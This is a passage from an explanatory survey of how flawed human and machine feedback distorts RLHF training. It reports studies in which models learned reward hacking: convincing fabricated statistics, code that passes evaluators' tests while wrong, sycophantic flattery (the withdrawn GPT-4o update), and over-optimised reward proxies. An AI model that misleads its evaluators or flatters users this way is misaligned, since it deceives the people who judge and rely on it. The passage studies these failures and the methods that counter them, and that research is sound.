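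The length problem also weakens the case for comparisons over rubrics. Comparisons beat rubrics by 12.7 percentage points, but if lawyers making quick comparisons favour longer answers, that bias raises their agreement with the intended order. Comparisons scored 57% on answers of equal length, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the 57% comes from a smaller set of pairs and the researchers didn't repeat the length test with rubrics. Rubrics also record which criteria an answer failed.

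In pairwise comparisons, lawyers with four to seven years of practice matched the intended order 74.3% of the time, while those with 20 years or more matched it only 55.7% of the time. The senior group had only seven people, so the difference may be partly chance. If it is real, either the most experienced lawyers were the worst judges or they disagreed with the researchers about what good work looks like. For example, a partner who has to read the memo may prefer the shorter one. Either way, the intended order and the judgment of senior experts can't both be reliable references here.

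Even a perfect judge would not have scored 100%, because the levels describe the instructions, not the finished texts. Some "good" answers will have turned out better than the "excellent" ones they were paired with. Suppose the intended order is correct for 80% of pairs. A perfect judge would match it 80% of the time. A lawyer who picks the better text 78% of the time would match it 67% of the time (0.78 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.2) if lawyers' errors are unrelated to these reversals, which is about what the study found. The real share of correctly ordered pairs is unknown, so 66.9% can't be read as the lawyers' accuracy.

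Researchers can be more confident which of two texts is better if they make one by damaging a single feature of the other. They could take an accurate lease summary and change the notice period from three months to one, without altering its length or tone. Hardly anyone would dispute which version is better, and an annotator who chose the altered one would have made a mistake. But such a pair tests only whether annotators notice that kind of error, not how they would weigh it against a clearer explanation.

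## What happens when a model is trained to please annotators

When a developer uses annotators only to measure a model, a few mistaken judgements do little harm. If annotators overrate one answer in twenty, the model's average score is slightly too high. Training on the same judgements is riskier, because it makes answers like the overrated ones more common.

### Choosing the best of several answers

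Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example of the effect. A model writes n answers to one prompt, and a scorer keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose a gardener asks why their tomato leaves are turning yellow. Most of the model's answers list the common causes, and some also explain how to tell them apart. A few confidently name the wrong cause and cite an invented study. Annotators tend to trust assertive text, so they give these answers the highest scores.

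| Answer | Share of answers | Oracle score | Annotator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the common causes | 70% | 5 | 5 |
| Explains how to tell them apart | 25% | 8 | 7 |
| Names the wrong cause, with an invented study | 5% | 2 | 9 |

Annotators' scores for a random sample of answers average 5.7, close to the average oracle score of 5.6. But if the gardener sees only the answer that annotators score highest out of n, that answer contains the invented study whenever at least one of the n does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

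| Answers to choose from | Chance of the invented study | Average annotator score | Average oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 19% | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 56% | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| 64 | 96% | 8.9 | 2.2 |

Picking from four answers helps, mostly by replacing lists of causes with better explanations. Picking from 64 almost always selects an answer with the invented study, even though the annotator score is at its highest. The annotators judge as well in the last row as in the first, but a larger n gives more chances to find the kind of answer they misjudge.

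Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it trains the model itself to write more such answers, along with any that only the reward model overrates.

### A reward model in the role of the oracle

To measure how far training can go before quality falls, researchers would need oracle scores for an enormous number of texts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. The researchers used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They used most of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

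They then optimised a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and checked the gold score along the way. As in the tomato example, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the gain R in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64. The constants α and β are fitted to the data. Roughly, α is the initial benefit of optimisation and β is how quickly that benefit wears off.

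The best-of-n curve is a parabola. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Beyond that point, the model's answers are worse than before optimisation. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the d at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

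Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting model. In these experiments, RLHF's usual penalty for this divergence worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

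Random error alone does not necessarily make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus unrelated noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. An answer 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average in gold score. Choosing high scorers still improves quality, but only by half as much as the proxy score suggests. Quality falls only if the proxy's errors are especially large among the answers it scores highest.

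The researchers think this happens mainly because optimisation produces texts unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) criticise the common assumption that a model is improving as long as its reward rises. One of their examples of what can go wrong is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program.

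### How much optimisation the data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons can withstand more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more. In their theoretical model, gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm.

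More data raises the limit very slowly. If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 3.3σ and a million allow about 4.5σ, so a hundred times as much annotation raises the limit by about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, as predicted, even when they added enough random error to reverse about a third of the labels. This is reassuring about random errors but is little evidence about shared bias, because the gold model that produced every label also served as the oracle. The researchers leave a test with human preferences to future work.

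Methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold scores. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

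Newer models show the same rise and fall. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A model of equal strength graded each one's work during training, while a stronger Claude model stood in for the expert. The expert's scores rose at first, then started to fall within a few hundred training steps. Even at their peak, they had risen only 8% as much for the stories and 39% as much for the research plans as they did when the models were trained directly on the expert's scores. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

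The oracle in all of these experiments is a language model, which makes its scores easy to collect but leaves out the annotators' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues' gold model had learned from annotators' choices. If annotators like invented studies, the gold model may score them highly, and a language model that learns to invent studies will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Researchers need human judges and tasks with known answers to study annotators' mistakes.

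### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen and colleagues used both. In the question-answering task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. Ten students, who could run their own tests, had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

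The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One imitated people who had judged such arguments without a time limit, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
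| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which restates the results, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. False approvals rose by 24.1 points on questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programs. Those figures cover only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training, so the increases did not come from the trained model facing harder questions. In the first column, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

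The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people do not account for the result.

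When answering questions, the trained model gave more convincing false evidence. Asked about redirecting money to open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with fabricated statistics about the billions that open access would add to the British and American economies. An evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. Before training, the model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. It sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and had subtler logical errors.

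Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but the evaluator still accepted it. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators could not easily follow the logic and had to rely on their tests. It also made fewer of the errors evaluators looked for first, such as lines that crash on unusual inputs.

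As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on the oracle score. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than with the flawed rewards. Human approval rose only slightly or fell, so someone judging by approval alone would have ranked this better method below training on the flawed rewards. In question answering, the training rewarded only the choice of answer, so the explanations stayed unconvincing and many evaluators said they were unsure.

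The experiment has limits. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Larger models make fewer mistakes on such tasks but may produce more convincing defences of the remaining ones, so it is hard to guess how the results would change. Evaluators with an hour instead of three minutes might have checked every quotation against the passage. The reward for programs only simulated human judgement, though fairly well. It had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

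### A dispute about the training

A more serious objection concerns the training itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and that these bugs may explain much of the result. They corrected and re-ran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. According to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, Wen maintains that the set-up was realistic.

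Another version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, agrees that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and says that this has already happened in commercial systems. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment also made real mistakes, whatever caused the model to write as it did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a flawed reward can produce text that misleads careful people, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so.

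*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some independent support. It compared a model before and after RLHF on tasks that included a simulated marketplace. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) all became more common in the marketplace task. Ratings and misleading language increased together, but that doesn't prove that the language caused the higher ratings.

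### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

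OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

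The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but a larger trial would only have measured more precisely how much people liked it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

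OpenAI had the data to investigate what happened, but it had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Some users may also have been right to approve of the warmer replies, since someone who wants comfort after a bad day can judge quite well whether a reply was comforting. Someone the model encourages to resign in anger is a less reliable judge, because they may click thumbs-up that night and regret it a month later.

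*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by counting only agreement with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation (not the β in the earlier formulas). Suppose 10% of a model's answers agree with a false belief and the rest correct it, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. Training with a strength of 1 raises agreement to 23%, and a strength of 3 raises it to 69%. If the model had initially agreed only 0.1% of the time, a strength of 3 would raise this to 2%, so a small bias in the reward does most damage when the model already gave both answers fairly often.

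Light training can also make the problem look solved. Suppose half of the answers agree with the user, and every correction gets a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% get 0 and 5% are charming enough to get 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, and at a training strength of 1, agreement falls from 50% to 42%. At a strength of 2, it rises to 74%, because the few charming answers now make up most of the output. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the size of this advantage predicted which way a model's behaviour would drift.

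### Persuasive is not the same as misleading

Current models are much better at changing people's minds than the ones Wen and colleagues trained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI models and people argued for British policy positions in text conversations. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The models' advantage seems to come mainly from making more factual claims per conversation.

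This doesn't show that AI misleads the people who judge it. A persuasive argument for a true conclusion improves a judgement, and some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Wen and colleagues also had to know which answers were wrong to say that evaluators were misled, and policy positions have no known correct answers.

The persuasion experiments do suggest that readers have little protection against a model's inaccurate claims. How strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The models' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months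 later. A rating collected right after a conversation may therefore reflect an opinion that the person won't hold for long.

An earlier set of experiments approximated best-of-n sampling with real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn of a conversation, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

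The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The selected replies contained more claims overall, and the loss of accuracy looks like a by-product of this. RLHF could likewise make a model less accurate if annotators reward detailed answers and can't tell which details are wrong, even if none of them prefers false claims.

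## Better-equipped annotators and machine judges

Annotators who can't tell which details of an answer are wrong may only need a search engine and time to use it. Those who had never heard of the toxin in reheated rice could have looked it up. A search engine wouldn't have helped the three psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, because they needed someone to make a rule. It would also do little for an annotator checking a forty-step proof, who needs a mathematician's training or something that points to the faulty step.

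### Search tools, written guidance and expertise

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how much such aids help annotators. While cleaning up 40 million preference pairs for training reward models, they had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. For one set, annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. For another, they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want, and how to judge that particular pair. For the third, they followed a full protocol that required them to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could ask strong language models for help but had to make the final decision themselves.

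| What annotators had | Reward model's average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting reward model) | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Guidance for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol with search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from bare annotation may be chance. The gain from the full protocol is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from annotators spending more time, since looking things up presumably slowed them down. Several of the benchmarks also test for objectively correct answers, where searching and running code help most, so the result is weaker evidence about judgements of tone or humour.

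The project's results also suggest that many labels in public preference data are wrong. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model, but the model did improve when the researchers reversed the labels on pairs that had failed their checks and added those pairs back.

Written guidance helps most when the standard itself is unclear. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, sorted 100 political texts by whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then wrote clearer definitions, with rules for what to include, what to exclude and how to treat mixed cases. When they sorted the texts again, agreement rose to 0.64. Working out the rules together may have helped them agree, but most recent language models, which were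 given only the written rules, also agreed with them more under the new version.

A clear scoring rule can still be a bad one. Nakamura and colleagues point out that coders could agree almost perfectly by counting a keyword, but that the count would usually measure the concept poorly. Lawyers who scored legal documents with detailed rubrics could barely tell stronger answers from weaker ones.

A search engine or a set of rules can't give annotators years of training. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 420 people recruited online. The majority answer was right for 69% of questions about finding facts, but for only 12.5% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge. Developers can hire specialists instead, but Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) report in *Metric Match* that an oncologist's labelling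 can cost up to $500 an hour and that some tasks take several hours.

### Helping annotators without leading them

An AI assistant can do the searching for an annotator, but the annotator may then adopt its conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that an annotator who gets a persuasive explanation along with the answer might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a human annotator.

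In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a form of help that avoids this. Online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the researchers compared these verdicts with labels from high-quality raters. An AI fact-checker that searched the web and quoted evidence was right 87.7% of the time. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%.

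But the workers' majority verdict was more accurate than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident (71.3% versus 60.5%). Using the workers' verdicts for only these sentences, and the fact-checker's for the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

The researchers then showed different workers different parts of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences. Workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided workers, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Other workers saw only search results and quoted evidence, and had to reach a verdict themselves. They were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was correct, and did no worse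 than unaided workers when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

Combining evidence-assisted workers with the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This comparison somewhat favours assistance, because the assisted workers came from a later round and many had probably had more practice. In a still later round, combining unassisted workers with the fact-checker in the same way reached 90.3%. By then individual workers were 82.7% accurate without help, evidence no longer helped them, and the full output with its confidence score made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the workers' improvement to practice. But workers in that round also judged only about 13 sentences an hour, compared with 25 in the first, so they may just have been taking more care.

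Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks and gained almost nothing. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of questions, and sending its least confident answers to people raised this to 69.3%. On another 8.9% of questions, the model was wrong and people were right, so sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence did not show which questions to send.

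On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers also showed people its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model had been right, but by only 5.3 points where it had been wrong, which could be chance. People mostly adopted good suggestions and rarely caught bad ones. Dividing questions into smaller parts helped with long documents and specialist knowledge but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts concerned a conversation's topic rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

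### Critiques and debates

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. When an annotator can't attend closely to everything, a critique can show them where to look. Someone with time to check only a few steps of the forty-step proof will reach the false one if the critic flags it. They still have to understand the step, and they lose time checking any faults the critic invents.

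OpenAI tested the idea on code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

In the debate method, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge can focus on the disputed points instead of checking everything. This works only if a true claim is easier to support before the judge than a false one, which is uncertain when both debaters are persuasive.

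*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested machine judges on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic's response to the proposer's defence raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for writing it.

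In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and after seeing its objections, the judge checked the solution less often and summarised the objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this resembles the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues saw in people. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Later rounds added no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be the better choice.

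People have also benefited from debates, though not by much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as whether the United States ever limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with two-sided debates, but stayed about the same with a single adviser arguing for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

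Guessing would give 50%, so the debates mostly raised people from below chance to slightly above it. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for machine judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues also tried a short form of debate, showing workers one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The arguments neither helped nor misled the workers, possibly because the workers ignored them.

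Debate could also supply the reward during training, which is a harder test because the debaters can learn what persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied this with one model proposing a solution, another criticising it and the first replying. RLAIF is the version of RLHF in which a model supplies the feedback. Carro and colleagues describe the study as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. They also cite an experiment in which training against a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also led the debaters to exploit the judge.

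### How a better judge can look worse

A machine judge might come closer to the oracle score than annotators do. The usual way of validating a judge can't detect this, because it measures how closely the judge agrees with annotators and counts every disagreement as the judge's error.

Suppose annotators choose the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs. Two machine judges then assess the same pairs.

| | Right on the 70 pairs annotators got right | Right on the 30 pairs annotators got wrong | True accuracy | Agreement with annotators |
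|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 65 | 25 | 90% | 70% |
| Judge B | 62 | 3 | 65% | 89% |

Judge B is less accurate than the annotators but makes the same mistakes, so it passes validation easily. Judge A corrects most of their mistakes, and each correction lowers its measured agreement with them. Even a perfect judge would agree with these annotators only 70% of the time. Taking a majority vote of the annotators' labels would not remove any bias they share.

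Unell and colleagues explicitly define the human scores as the ground truth, as is usual. Their method estimates a judge's agreement with people from a subset of the texts. It tries random subsets and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole collection. People then label only that subset. The method needed about a third fewer human labels than random selection for the same accuracy. Agreement is a sensible thing to measure if a developer wants to know whether a judge can replace its current annotators, but even a precise estimate of it doesn't show whether the judge or the annotators are right when they disagree.

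### Machine judges and annotators against another standard

To compare a machine judge with human annotators fairly, researchers have to score both against a separate standard. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this at Airbnb in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*. An expert auditor labelled 522 customer-support cases, checking whether a model's summary covered the customer's problem, recorded what the support agent had promised and was true to the conversation. GPT-4o and human annotators answered the same yes-or-no questions. The human answer for each case was the majority vote of three passes.

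| | Accuracy: GPT-4o | Accuracy: annotators | F1: GPT-4o | F1: annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's problem | 97.4% | 95.9% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Agent's promises | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Truthfulness | 93.5% | 92.9% | 0.53 | 0.39 |

GPT-4o and the annotators differ in accuracy on truthfulness by about three cases. The gap is clearer in F1, which combines how many cases of a given kind an evaluator catches with how many of its alarms are correct, where 1 is perfect. The figures suggest that these cases were rare, and they were presumably the faulty summaries. On truthfulness, GPT-4o caught 73% of them and the annotators 46%, though more than half of the alarms from each were false. GPT-4o also worked about 15 times as fast. The advantage depends on one auditor's labels and on narrow questions, but it shows that a machine judge can be at least as good as the annotators it replaces.

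The result was different for cultural errors. *JuICE* (2026) collected stories, ideas and advice that language models had written for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers marked anything that seemed wrong. In one story set in Bangladesh, a character visits a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. An Indonesian story treats jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals.

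The best machine judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of only 0.51. Judges were better at finding obvious language mistakes and factual errors than at detecting omissions. The six best caught between 19% and 31% of cases where a response left out essential cultural context. Giving one judge definitions and examples of each kind of error raised the share of errors it caught from 34% to 39%, but also increased its false alarms.

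Human readers are the standard here too, but for good reason, since whether a story feels wrong to Indonesian readers depends largely on how they react. They still missed many errors on first reading, when each person marked an average of 2.26 per response, compared with about 7.1 in the final collection. Two people read each response, so even if they never marked the same error, more than a third of the final errors must have come from the two machine judges that helped build the collection. People confirmed these errors once they saw them.

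*JuICE* provides a real example of the problem with validating judges on human labels. When it counted only errors that people had found themselves, Gemini's F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.25. The share of errors Gemini caught fell much less, from 55% to 46%, so most of the drop must come from counting more of its reports as false alarms. Many of these were presumably real errors that people had missed and later confirmed.

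Nakamura and colleagues did not choose a standard. They took one classification task from each of 14 published political science studies and gave the same instructions to the three doctoral students, 13 language models and 165 crowd workers. In the seven tasks where the students agreed most with each other, their agreement was 0.61 on the scale described earlier, and all but one of the models agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the students' agreement with each other was 0.28, and the models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

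The models also matched students' labels less often on texts that the students disagreed about. In the more reliable tasks, they matched one student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66% when those two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many disagreements come from ambiguous texts or instructions, so a mismatch between a person and a model shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. They suggest using disagreement among models to choose which texts people should review. This would miss texts that every model mislabels in the same way. Equal agreement also doesn't show that the students' or the models' labels are close to correct.

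### Errors that judges share with the models they score

Language model judges have their own biases. Unell and colleagues list preferences for answers in a particular position, longer answers, and answers written by the judge's own model. Annotators often prefer longer answers too, so a judge that shares this preference will look more accurate when developers validate it on human labels.

Some weaknesses have diminished as models improved. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 59.8%, not far above guessing, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2%. But when they had language models filter training pairs without human help, their reward model's score rose by only 0.1 points. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had labelled added another 0.9 points.

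Errors that a judge shares with the model it scores are harder to remove. If a model's answers wrongly state that thorough reheating makes any rice safe, a judge based on the same model will probably approve them. Training then makes the error more common while the judge's scores rise. Yang and colleagues describe the same danger in methods that reward a model for being confident or for giving the same answer repeatedly, since these can reinforce any mistake shared by most of its answers. A judge from another company may help less than expected, because even leading models from different companies share many errors.

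Annotators can therefore be useful even where they are less accurate than the judge, as long as they make different mistakes. They might catch the bad advice about rice even if they did worse than the judge on most other questions.

Developers can also limit what a judge sees. Yang and colleagues describe ZeroGUI, a system for training agents that operate a computer. Its judge is given screenshots of what the agent did, but not the agent's claim of success. The system also gives a reward only if the judge reaches the same verdict every time it is run. This reduces false rewards but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

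### Making scarce expert feedback go further

If neither ordinary annotators nor machine judges are good enough, developers can ask experts, but an expert can't read every output a model produces in training. The experiments in which Ye and Benton trained small models to write stories and research plans also tested how to use a limited amount of expert feedback to grade many outputs. The Claude model that stood in for the expert wrote detailed comments on a sample of outputs, and a weaker model learned from those comments how to grade the rest. As training changed the outputs, the researchers collected new comments and updated the grader.

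For each method, the table shows what fraction it achieved of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, and how much less expert feedback it needed.

| How the grader learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| From advice or examples in its instructions | Up to 35%, with a fiftieth of the feedback | Up to 35%, with a thirtieth |
| From further training on the expert's comments | About 80% with up to 20 times less; 100% with a third | 100% with a tenth |

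For research plans, putting advice in the grader's instructions was no better than never updating the grader. Training the grader further worked much better. A grader that learned from comments alone did as well as one that learned from both comments and scores. One that learned only from scores was much easier to exploit, and after each update the quality of the stories began to fall again within 200 training steps. A score of 60 doesn't show whether the plot or the dialogue was at fault, so the grader may learn to reward something that happened to appear in good stories but didn't make them good.

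These savings are relative to training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. The lighter version for research plans still began with 3,000 expert reports and added 1,500 at each update. If a human expert needed half an hour per report, the first batch would take 1,500 hours. Human experts also get tired and disagree with each other, whereas a single model wrote all the comments in these experiments. The experiments show that a weak grader can learn a stronger judge's standard, but they don't test whether that standard is right.

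### Rewards from tests and real outcomes

In much of mathematics and coding, automatic checks already replace annotators, and winning a game can also serve as a reward. Confident prose doesn't affect these rewards, and a machine can apply them to any number of attempts. People usually still write the tests or reference answers, and Yang and colleagues note that new tasks may need new ones.

A result at the end doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. One method, Math-Shepherd, estimates the value of each step in a calculation by having a model finish the calculation several times from that point:

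value of a step = continuations that reach the correct answer / all continuations

If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. No annotator has to read the step. However, the score measures how likely the model is to reach the answer from there, so a faulty step can score well if the model usually recovers from it.

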